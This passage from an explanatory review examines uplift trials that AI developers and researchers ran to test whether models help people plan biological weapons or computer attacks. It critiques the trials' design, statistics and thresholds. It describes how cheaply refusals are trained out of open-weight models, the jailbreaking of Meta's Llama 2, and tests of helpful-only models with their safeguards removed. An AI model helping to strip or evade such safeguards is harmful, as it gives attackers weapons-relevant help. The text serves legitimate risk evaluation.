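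OpenAI reported these experts' opinions, not their scores, and described no comparison group. People's impressions of their own speed are poor evidence of uplift. When OpenAI timed the participants in the GPT-4 trial, it found that the model saved them no time. The experts may well have been right about o1-preview, though, which was a stronger model.

In the other test, 44 biologists made 5,575 comparisons, each between a written answer from one of several models and one from a human expert who had used the internet. They judged o1-preview's answer more accurate than the expert's 72% of the time, and GPT-4o's 51.5% of the time. The standard was demanding, because the human answers came from the three highest-scoring experts on each question in the GPT-4o trial. But the test measured only the quality of the models' answers, and nobody used them to carry out a task. It is also weak evidence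 about the public version, which consistently refused questions about some of the stages.

OpenAI concluded that o1-preview did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because creating one requires laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. That conclusion drew criticism because neither test included novices or laboratory work. OpenAI also had the models answer written questions about laboratory problems, but the results do not clearly support its conclusion either.

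In an update that December, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1-preview scored 36% on a published test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, close to the expert average of 38.4%. On multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, every model tested beat the median expert, though none matched the combined answers of a group of experts. A model that does this well might be quite useful to a beginner with a failed experiment, but it might be useless if the beginner cannot describe what went wrong. Written questions cannot show which is the case, but a laboratory trial with novices could.

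The same update covered the full version of o1. Biologists judged its answers more accurate than the experts' 75% of the time, and six biologists who used it for a week again found it useful. OpenAI left the rating at "Medium".

The rating changed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the system as "High" in biology and chemistry and activate the corresponding safeguards. A model met the threshold for "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was acting as a precaution, as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

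OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small steps could cross it even if no single step looked decisive. This is a sensible response to the problem of measuring each model only against its predecessor, and it fits OpenAI's 2024 point about false negatives.

The biology evaluations that OpenAI listed for ChatGPT agent still did not test novices directly. Instead, seven experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the system and rated how much it could help people with different levels of training. They expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, partly because the system sometimes gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced attacker by months. But they also warned about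 resourceful, persistent novices.

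## Trials with open-weight models: Llama 2 and Llama 3

OpenAI let only vetted experts at a secure site use its research-only GPT-4, which did not refuse requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can make a similar version by training the refusals away. They can also leave out any safety classifier, since the person running the model decides whether to run one. The attack success rate then no longer limits an attacker, but how much the model knows and how well they can draw on it still do.

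Removing the refusals is also cheap. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report that versions of Meta's smallest Llama 2 model with the refusals removed appeared within two days of its release. They estimate that renting the hardware to train the largest Llama 2 model would cost $3 million to $6 million. The version without refusals that they used cost its makers about $200.

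It is much harder to tell whether such a model makes its users more dangerous. Of the studies described below, only Meta's two trials of Llama 3 compared people's work with a model to work done with the internet alone. Both trials tested models from 2024, and neither found a significant difference.

### Llama 2 with and without its refusals

Gopal and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the MIT classroom exercise, recruited 17 people in the Boston area. Some were complete non-experts, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology but not virology. The participants had one to three hours to find out whether they could obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The team chose a virus that they thought would probably not spread today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants.

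Every participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B side by side. One was Meta's released chat model, with its refusal training intact. Independent developers had trained the other, which the team called "Spicy", to answer everything, and the team then trained it further on published virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the chatbots could not supply.

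Gopal and colleagues wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, so they instructed participants to make their pretended malicious intentions obvious. If Meta's model refused every openly malicious request, it could stand in for that future model, and the Spicy version would show what happened to the safeguards once the weights were public. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. Meta's model almost always refused their requests, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to answer, often after a remark about ethics or the law.

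To judge the results, the team privately listed the information needed for several possible routes and checked the chat logs against the list. No participant gathered everything needed for any route, though one came very close. Several learned that someone with suitable laboratory skills could feasibly obtain the virus. All but one said that the Spicy version was much more helpful than the other, as would be expected, since the other refused to help.

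When the team asked the Spicy version directly for the information participants had missed, it could supply every piece. In the team's own tests, the model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user recognised and ignored its mistakes. The participants often could not do this, and lost considerable time to invented facts and citations. The team had also written the checklist, so they knew what to ask. The participants' results are therefore a better guide to what a beginner would get from the model.

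According to Gopal and colleagues, Meta's released model had the same capabilities, but users had to jailbreak it laboriously to get past its refusals.

### The missing internet-only group

The main objection to the exercise is that nobody worked with the internet alone. It compared a model that answers with a model that refuses, and every participant had access to both, so it cannot show how many checklist items they would have found with a search engine.

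Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that a user could find the information online or in print. But they argue that a model helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, because it simplifies technical material and saves them from searching many pages. They add that people's behaviour depends on how easy and feasible something looks.

This may well be true, and it resembles Götting's argument that gathering scattered information is a form of help. But the claim is about speed and effort, so the team could have tested it by giving a comparison group the same amount of time and a search engine, then counting how much of the checklist they completed. Without that group, the team gave a reason why uplift might exist but did not measure it.

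The paper also combines claims with very different amounts of support. There is strong evidence that people can remove a released model's refusals, but much weaker evidence that the altered model brings a beginner closer to obtaining a pandemic virus, since no participant completed a route and nobody knows how far they would have got with the internet alone. In a personal post, *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023) liked much of the work by his colleagues at SecureBio but thought the paper lacked a single clear message.

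Gopal and colleagues mainly concluded that releasing future models would do more harm than good, though releasing current ones arguably did not yet. They proposed that developers who release model weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for catastrophic damage and have to insure against it. Their forecast assumes that models will become more knowledgeable and make fewer mistakes. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023, but the exercise could not test it.

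### Meta's trial of chemical and biological planning

Meta ran the missing comparison for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a plan-rating trial in which teams of two worked through six-hour scenarios, planning either a chemical or a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3. Access to the model produced no significant uplift.

The design resembles RAND's, but it gives teams less time and adds chemical attacks. A team of two working for six hours has 12 person-hours of labour, compared with up to 240 for a RAND cell. If a model helps mainly by speeding up searches, a short exercise is well suited to detecting that benefit, because the internet-only teams have little time to catch up. A long exercise would better test whether a model can help a team get past a difficult technical problem.

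Meta's headline finding comes without a confidence interval, so, as with RAND's trial, a moderate benefit remains possible.

The result also applies only to Llama 3 as Meta set it up for the trial. An attacker could download the weights, remove any remaining refusals and train the model on specialist literature. This training may help less than expected. When Gopal and colleagues trained the Spicy version on virology papers for about $20, its accuracy and capabilities did not appreciably improve, but a better-funded attacker could do much more training.

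Meta disclosed far less about its testing of Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. It published no results from a trial with novices, so Llama 4 adds nothing to the evidence on uplift.

### Novice and expert hackers with Llama 3

Meta also tested whether Llama 3 helped people break into computers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, which means attacking systems to test them. The other half were novices, though they had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux terminal.

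Participants tried to take control of practice machines that a commercial training service provides for "capture the flag" exercises. The researchers divided the task into four phases: scanning the network, finding a possible weakness, exploiting it, and gaining full control. Each participant spent an hour on one machine with a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family. A reviewer checked terminal records to confirm which phases each person completed.

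Wan and colleagues call the model "unmoderated". No classifier seems to have screened the conversations, but it is unclear from the term whether the model kept its refusal training. They do say that they used helpful-only versions in a separate test of phishing.

| | 31 novices | 31 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model | 39, against 32 without it (22% more) | 6% fewer than without it |
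| Average time saved per phase | 9 minutes 12 seconds | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| *p*-value for the difference in phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model | 22 | 17 |

The time savings cover only people who reached the same phase in both hours. The *p*-values come from a test that compares how quickly each group completed phases and accounts for people who never finished them.

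With 31 novices and four phases, the highest possible total was 124 completed phases. In each of the two hours, the novices averaged about one phase, and none gained full control of a machine with or without the model.

A 22% gain could still matter if it were real. Treating every phase as an independent event gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 1.9 for the ratio of phases completed with the model to phases completed without it, so the novices may have done anywhere from slightly worse to nearly twice as well with Llama 3. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could detect only large effects, and at one point they call any benefit for novices "marginal and inconsistent". Elsewhere they call the uplift negligible, but the results are too imprecise to support that conclusion.

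The order of the two hours is a more serious problem. Each person attacked the two machines in random order, so any difference in difficulty should largely cancel out. But everyone used the model only in the second hour. What people learned in the first hour could have made the model look helpful, while tiredness could have made it look useless. Some participants may also have had to hurry to get to their next meeting. If half the participants had used the model first, the researchers could have separated its effect from those of learning, tiredness and haste.

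The trial also had smaller problems. One person let the model finish its slow answers because they thought the observers would want the full text. An outage forced seven experts to do their second hour on a later day. Both machines came from the easiest categories on the training service, so the trial cannot show whether Llama 3 would help with harder targets.

The survey is another reason to distrust people's own impressions of uplift. More than half the experts said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but as a group they completed fewer phases with it. Across all participants, the time a person saved was almost unrelated to how helpful they found the model, with correlations below 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The only statistically significant benefit in the survey was that novices found the work less mentally demanding. Outside the trial, that could keep someone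 from giving up, but a one-hour exercise is too short to test this.

### When the model does the hacking

Much of the recent evidence on hacking comes from models acting alone. This is mainly because a model that can type commands and read the results can attempt the whole job, whereas in biology a person has to do the laboratory work.

In an early test of this kind, Wan and colleagues connected four models, including Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo, to an attacking computer and let each try to break into a deliberately vulnerable Windows machine. Across 85 runs, the models were good at finding out what was on the network but usually failed to get much further, and none completed a challenge that the researchers had rated high-risk. The researchers used a simple set-up and did not ask the models to plan or check their work. They warned that attackers who knew more about hacking, or spent longer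 improving the set-up, might succeed.

Automated tests are much easier to run than trials with people. A developer can run them repeatedly, on isolated machines, whenever a new model is ready. The human trial took 12 supervised sessions over two weeks, and of the 141 employees who volunteered, 97 were eligible and 62 finished. By the time a human trial has recruited its volunteers, the model may be out of date. The Llama 3 tests date from July 2024, so they are a poor guide to how well current models hack.

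The change of method also changes what "uplift" means. When a model acts alone, the test measures the share of tasks it completes and does not compare people who have the model with people who don't. Developers often compare that share with other models' results, which shows which model is better at the tasks but not how much any of them would help a particular person.

Estimating uplift from such a test requires an assumption about the user. If a model can carry out an entire attack after a single instruction, a novice could achieve almost everything the model can, and the uplift would be roughly the difference between the model's ability and the novice's own. An expert would gain less on each attack but could run many copies of the model at once. If the model keeps getting stuck, the result depends on whether the user can correct it. An automated test may then underestimate what a skilled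 person could do with the model, because nobody steps in when the model makes a mistake.

The phishing test had a similar limit. Wan and colleagues had a helpful-only Llama 3 405B write messages to 250 fictional victims, all played by another language model, and asked four people to rate a small sample of the conversations. On a five-point scale for persuasion, the raters gave Llama 3 an average of 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. No human fraudster attempted the same task, so the scores cannot show whether the model would have made a fraudster more successful. They also cannot show how real people would have responded.

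### OpenAI's worst-case test

Testing an open-weight model in its released form may underestimate what an attacker could do with it, because the attacker can improve the model as well as remove its refusals. To account for this, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company was considering for release, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges.

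On OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model that the company rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions. OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High". Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

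This tests an open-weight release better than running the model with its refusals in place. OpenAI knew the model well and had excellent training tools, so most attackers at the time would have struggled to do better. But training methods improve and become cheaper, so the result estimates the worst case as of August 2025, and a later attacker might exceed it.

A model that scores below o3 can still be quite capable, because OpenAI had already judged its models before ChatGPT agent to be close to the "High" threshold.

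More importantly for the question of uplift, Wallace and colleagues tested the model without human users, although OpenAI's threshold concerns help for novices. Such tests can suggest that a model lacks the information to be much help, but they cannot show whether a novice could use the information from a model that scores well.

### Beam and Kimi K3

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes later tests of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. On 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam answered 61% correctly. The median expert scored below 31% on questions chosen to match their own field.

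Reflection AI also recruited 20 novices with no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and no education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and ten only Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored each plan against 14 indicators of whether it would work in a laboratory.

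Nine of the ten people who used Beam and eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant.

The models' refusals may explain some of the zeros. Reflection AI does not mention removing them for the trial, and in a separate test Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If refusals did cause some of the zeros, the trial understates what an attacker could get from a copy altered to stop refusing.

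Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish this, because no group worked without a model. It compared Beam with Kimi K3 because the company wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from open-weight models already available. That is a reasonable question before a release, but the comparison would show no difference whether the two models were equally dangerous or equally harmless. If novices with only the internet would all have scored zero, the person who reached 56 with Kimi K3 might even be a sign of uplift, but one such person in a group of ten, without a control group, is too little evidence to tell.

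## Anthropic's trials with models that do not refuse, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run trials that, unlike Reflection AI's, include a group with only internet access. Other participants also have a version of Claude with its safeguards removed.

These trials found larger gains than those by RAND, OpenAI and Meta. In 2025, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Even so, every participant made errors that would have made the plan fail.

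Anthropic usually reports such results as a ratio of average scores, in this case 2.53. A higher ratio for a later model does not necessarily mean that the model is more dangerous, because Anthropic changed the task, the participants, the time limit and the scoring over the course of the trials.

Few developers have published similar trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic, but it omits the trials that OpenAI and Meta ran in 2024.

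### Why Anthropic removes the safeguards

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that trusted testers need the model without safeguards so that the company can measure the model's full capabilities. The result estimates how much a user would gain if every safeguard failed. A successful jailbreak matters little if that gain is small, but if it is large, the developer has to rely on its safeguards and needs to know how well they work.

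The true maximum could be higher than this estimate. A trial with people takes time, so Anthropic often runs it on an earlier snapshot, a copy of the model saved before training ended. The snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 was probably less capable than the version Anthropic released. The finished versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which had safety training, also scored higher than the helpful-only versions on one automated virology test. For later models, Anthropic used automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model.

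Participants in the 2025 trials also received no advice on how to use Claude's tools. An experienced user might get more help from the same model.

### Claude 3 with and without safeguards

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) describes a trial that compared three kinds of access: internet search only, Claude 3 with its safeguards, and Claude 3 without them. Participants answered harmful questions about biology, and Anthropic measured their accuracy and the time they took.

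People who used the model without safeguards were faster and slightly more accurate than those with only internet search. People who used it with safeguards did no better on either measure.

The Claude 3 trial is a rare direct test of the effect of safeguards. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 could not measure this. Taken at face value, the Claude 3 result suggests that the safeguards removed whatever small benefit the model offered.

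The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic summarised the result in two sentences, without scores or confidence intervals, and called the gain "what we believe is a minor uplift". It compared each model group with the internet-only group but did not report a test comparing the two model groups. The difference between a small gain in one group and none in the other could easily be due to chance. Because the unrestricted model helped so little, the trial could not show whether safeguards would also limit the uplift from a model that helped a lot.

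Anthropic had decided in advance to consult experts and read the transcripts closely if people below expert level were more than 25% more accurate with the model than with Google alone. Claude 3 did not reach this warning threshold.

Anthropic used the result in applying its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's capabilities. At the time, the policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a weapon and use it. It reached the ASL-4 threshold if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic placed Claude 3 at ASL-2, below both thresholds.

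### Planning the acquisition of a weapon

A year later, Anthropic had participants write plans instead of answering questions. For its system card on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, it ran two trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric, a list of points that a good plan had to get right.

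One trial used outside contractors, who averaged 24% with the internet only and 50% with the model. The other used Anthropic's own employees, who averaged 27% and 57%. In both trials, the average with the model was about 2.1 times the average without it, which is some evidence that the effect did not depend on one unusual group.

Scores varied much more among employees who had the model (57% ± 20%) than among those who did not (27% ± 9%), and one employee with the model reached 91%. An average can hide a few people who get far more out of a model than the rest, and those people matter most for misuse. But even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes.

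The best-known trial followed in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write the same kind of plan, and Deloitte graded the results again. Participants with a model could also use Claude's research tool and let the model reason at length before answering.

| Access | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
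| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

A gain of 38 points is large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small. RAND's red cells, by comparison, did slightly worse with a model than without one.

Anthropic presents its result as an important update to RAND's and notes that models had improved greatly since 2023, which probably explains a large part of the change in results. But Anthropic had also removed the refusals that slowed RAND's teams, and it graded plans against a detailed rubric, while RAND's experts gave overall scores for feasibility. The two trials differ in too many ways to show how much of the change came from better models.

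The ratio of 2.53 compares average marks, not success rates, so it isn't a risk ratio. No participant in any group wrote a plan free of critical failures, so if success means a plan that would work, the success rate was zero with or without the model.

### A rule for reading the ratio

Anthropic interpreted the ratio using two thresholds it had first published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its analysis of how attacks might happen suggested that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. A result in between would need more investigation.

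The limits came from thinking about real attacks, in which people also need materials, practical skill and persistence. Anthropic conceded that a written plan is a much weaker test, but said it applied similar limits to be conservative.

This is conservative only if ratios of written scores tend to be higher than ratios of real success rates, which is doubtful because scores stop at 100%. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4, and no model could have reached the limit of 5. Real success rates can start much lower, which allows larger ratios. If a model raised someone's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio would be 10.

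Anthropic also had an alternative mark of 0.8. If this refers to the average score, as the 80% mark for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, a model could have reached it with a ratio of only 3.2.

The lower limit is more useful. Opus 4 would have exceeded it with an average score above 70%, and the group scored 63%. With so few people, a difference of seven points could easily be luck. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the limit of 2.8. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.1 to 2.5 and stays below it. (If the ± figures describe the uncertainty in the averages, both intervals are wider.)

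### The safeguard decision of May 2025

Anthropic's rule allowed it to call Opus 4 acceptable, because 2.53 is less than 2.8. But the company decided the result was too close to rule out ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that level requires. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

The safeguards included classifiers aimed at a narrow category of dangerous biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear material. In September 2025, Anthropic was still applying them only to the Opus 4 family.

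The decision also rested on other evidence. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two automated tests in which it worked through long virology tasks by itself. Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as a sign of ASL-3 capability and a score below 0.50 as grounds for ruling it out. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in certain steps toward obtaining a weapon. They also found that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

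Anthropic said it could no longer be confident that Opus 4 was unable to give significant help to people with basic technical training. This is a weaker claim than saying the model could help a novice build a weapon, although people sometimes cite the decision as proof of that.

This is a sensible standard for a decision about safeguards. The confidence interval above includes ratios well over 2.8, and adding unnecessary classifiers does far less harm than leaving them off a model that needs them. But the published rule did little to settle the decision, since Anthropic set a threshold below which risk was acceptable, obtained a result below it, and then used its judgement.

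### Protocols written by experts

Once Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic needed to know whether later models required ASL-4. It therefore gave a harder task to people with more training: participants with doctoral-level expertise had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, under which a protocol could have up to 18 critical failures.

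In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported these results:

| Model, safeguards removed | Average score with the model | Ratio to internet only | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Anthropic had registered two warning signs in advance: a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures among people with the model. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was just below 2. The published ratio implies that the internet-only group averaged about 34%, so one more percentage point in the model group's average would have raised the ratio above 2.

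The result depended on the comparison group. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial, with and without the model, had four days for the task, while those in the Opus 4 trial had two. Judging from the published ratio, the two-day internet-only group averaged about 27%. Compared with that group, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of 2.4.

Anthropic was right to compare people who had the same amount of time, since the extra days would otherwise have counted as help from the model. But a company can't learn much from a warning sign alone if it depends on a single percentage point in a small trial.

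For its next model, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic changed what counted as an important signal from an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures to an average of fewer than 1.8. Anthropic said it made the change after further analysis and advice from experts, and that the new figure better reflected the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex protocol into physical work.

A rough calculation supports the change. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, about 1 protocol in 180 would have no failures when the average is 4.5, compared with about 1 in 7 when the average is 1.8. These proportions are only illustrative because real mistakes cluster. Someone who misunderstands one step will probably get related steps wrong. Still, with an average of 4.5 failures, most protocols are far from working.

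The new threshold didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6. Participants who used it averaged 6.6 critical failures, too many to cross either line.

The participants who used Opus 4.6 also did worse than those who had used Opus 4.5, averaging 52% compared with 61%. The Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, which may account for the difference. Anthropic had revised the Opus 4.5 figures, having reported an average of 66.8% and 5.8 critical failures a few months earlier and now giving 61% and 5.6.

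Anthropic ran another trial for Opus 4.6 to test creativity, because a team developing a new kind of weapon could not simply follow the literature. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write a report on a novel biological workflow. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet.

Before the trial, Anthropic decided that the result would be concerning only if the difference was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded. The graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to work. Scores did not differ significantly between people who used Opus 4.6 and people who used Opus 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the model speeds up research and brainstorming but does not provide the advance beyond existing knowledge that a novel threat would need.

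Anthropic kept Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at ASL-3, but wrote that the margin for ruling out ASL-4 was narrowing. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule anything out, so it relied mainly on human trials and expert questioning.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the new thresholds

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and stopped using AI Safety Levels to name its capability thresholds. Anthropic explains the replacements in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to only a few partners because of the model's hacking abilities.

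**CB-1** covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background create or obtain such a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold.

**CB-2** covers novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help capable attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19. The old ASL-4 threshold described help to state programmes and did not require the harm to be so large.

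Anthropic again used a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot for its human trials. In a comparison involving 33 people with doctorates, the average scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.7.

*Section 2*, part of an online summary of the system card, reports that people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures on the virology protocol. That was fewer than with any earlier model, but nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial, participants planned catastrophic biological scenarios, and graders found no plan that both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed.

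The figure of 4.3 makes the earlier change of threshold more important. Mythos Preview, the next model, would have crossed the limit of 4.5 that Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5, a result the company then called an important signal of increasing capability. It did not come close to the new limit of 1.8. The new limit may well be the better one, as the calculation above suggests, but Anthropic adopted it after seeing results from earlier rounds.

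Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1. The model could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts a lot of time, so Anthropic applied strong classifiers. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, because the model reasoned poorly about open-ended scientific problems and was bad at telling promising ideas from poor ones. Experts who questioned the model gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, and none chose the highest, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the same summary.

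The CB-2 judgement depends on what "significantly help" means. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, the phrase already applies to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make capable teams more productive in general. Anthropic had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy to match.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but considered this judgement much less clear than before. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That is very close to the wording of CB-2, so the decision depends on whether the help extends to novel weapons of extraordinary destructiveness.

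The following month, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. But a model can be weaker overall and still give better help with biology.

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, describes the Fable models as a way to offer Mythos-level capabilities more widely. When two products share a model, a trial without safeguards estimates the uplift that either could give a user if its safeguards were absent. The products differ in how hard it is for a user to get that uplift.

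### Why the ratios are not a trend

Anthropic's headline ratios fell from 2.53 for Opus 4 in May 2025 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 six months later and about 1.7 for Mythos Preview in 2026. Nothing else in the system cards suggests that the models became less dangerous.

| Model | Trial | With the model | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Acquisition plan, contractors | 50% | 24% | 2.1 |
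| Claude Opus 4 | Acquisition plan, contractors | 63% | 25% | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Virology protocol, experts | 50% | about 27% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Virology protocol, experts | 67% | about 34% | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 33 people with doctorates | 64% | 37% | about 1.7 |

(The two approximate internet-only scores are calculated from the published ratios.)

Opus 4 appears in two rows, with ratios of 2.53 and 1.82, from trials with different tasks and participants. Experts with only the internet can already do part of a task that would be too hard for a novice, which tends to lower the ratio. Here the protocol was also harder than the plan, which partly offset that effect.

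The ratio also depends heavily on how well people do without a model. Internet-only participants in the Mythos Preview comparison averaged 37%, so the highest possible ratio was about 2.7. Participants with the model would have had to average 94% to match Opus 4's ratio of 2.53.

The ratio also depends on the scoring rubric. After Deloitte updated its rubric for acquisition plans, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, although the model had not changed. On the updated rubric, Opus 4 scored much higher, at 2.53. Someone who compared the two system cards without noticing the new rubric would see a rise from only 2.1 to 2.53 and underestimate the difference between the models.

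Comparisons within one trial are more reliable than comparisons between trials. One trial used the same task, rubric and internet-only group for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the gap between their results probably reflects a difference between the models, though testing an early snapshot of Sonnet 4 may have widened it.

The counts of critical failures on the virology protocol come closest to a consistent series across trials, because the task stayed roughly the same. They fell from 9.57 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 8.36 with Opus 4 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5, rose to 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and fell to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The time limits varied and the groups were small, so the changes from one trial to the next mean little. The overall decline is still better evidence about the direction of progress than the ratios, which suggest the opposite.

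### Objections and Anthropic's answers

Critics have objected to the size of the trials, to Anthropic's control over its own thresholds, and to the secrecy around the grading.

With 8 to 10 people per group, a trial can detect a gain as large as Opus 4's but can't measure it precisely. Anthropic responds that it never relies on one trial. It combines human trials with automated tests and expert questioning, and under its policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision after considering all the evidence. This response was stronger in 2025, when the automated tests could still separate safe models from worrying ones. Most of those tests have since stopped being informative, so Anthropic now depends more on small trials and expert opinion. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed its growing reliance on subjective judgements as a warning sign.

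*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, written mostly by researchers at Amazon, is harsher. It describes Anthropic's assessments as qualitative judgements without control groups, randomisation or predefined statistical thresholds. In fact, the plan-rating trials did have control groups, and Anthropic set numerical limits in advance. The rest of the criticism is stronger, because those limits applied to average scores and ignored statistical uncertainty. Anthropic's descriptions of the trials, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, call them controlled but do not mention random assignment or say whether graders knew who had used a model.

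Unequal groups could hardly explain a 38-point gain among contractors with similar backgrounds, but they might explain the few points that separated Opus 4.5 from its warning line. If the graders knew who had used a model, that could also have shifted the scores.

Anthropic had an outside firm do the grading, but it chose the limits itself, decided when to change them and judged what each result meant. Its record doesn't show a consistent bias. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards than its own rule required, and in 2026 it relaxed a limit that its next model would have crossed. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might update the limit as it learned more, and had called the original limit highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Having an outside body approve such changes before the next trial would remove much of the doubt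 about them.

The rubrics are private, and Anthropic also withholds some thresholds and results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi preferred that model's 150-page card to Google's brief overview of its own tests, but complained that Anthropic had several times described a test without publishing the results. Anthropic considers the details sensitive, and says it shares its complete assessments with the outside partners who test its models before release.

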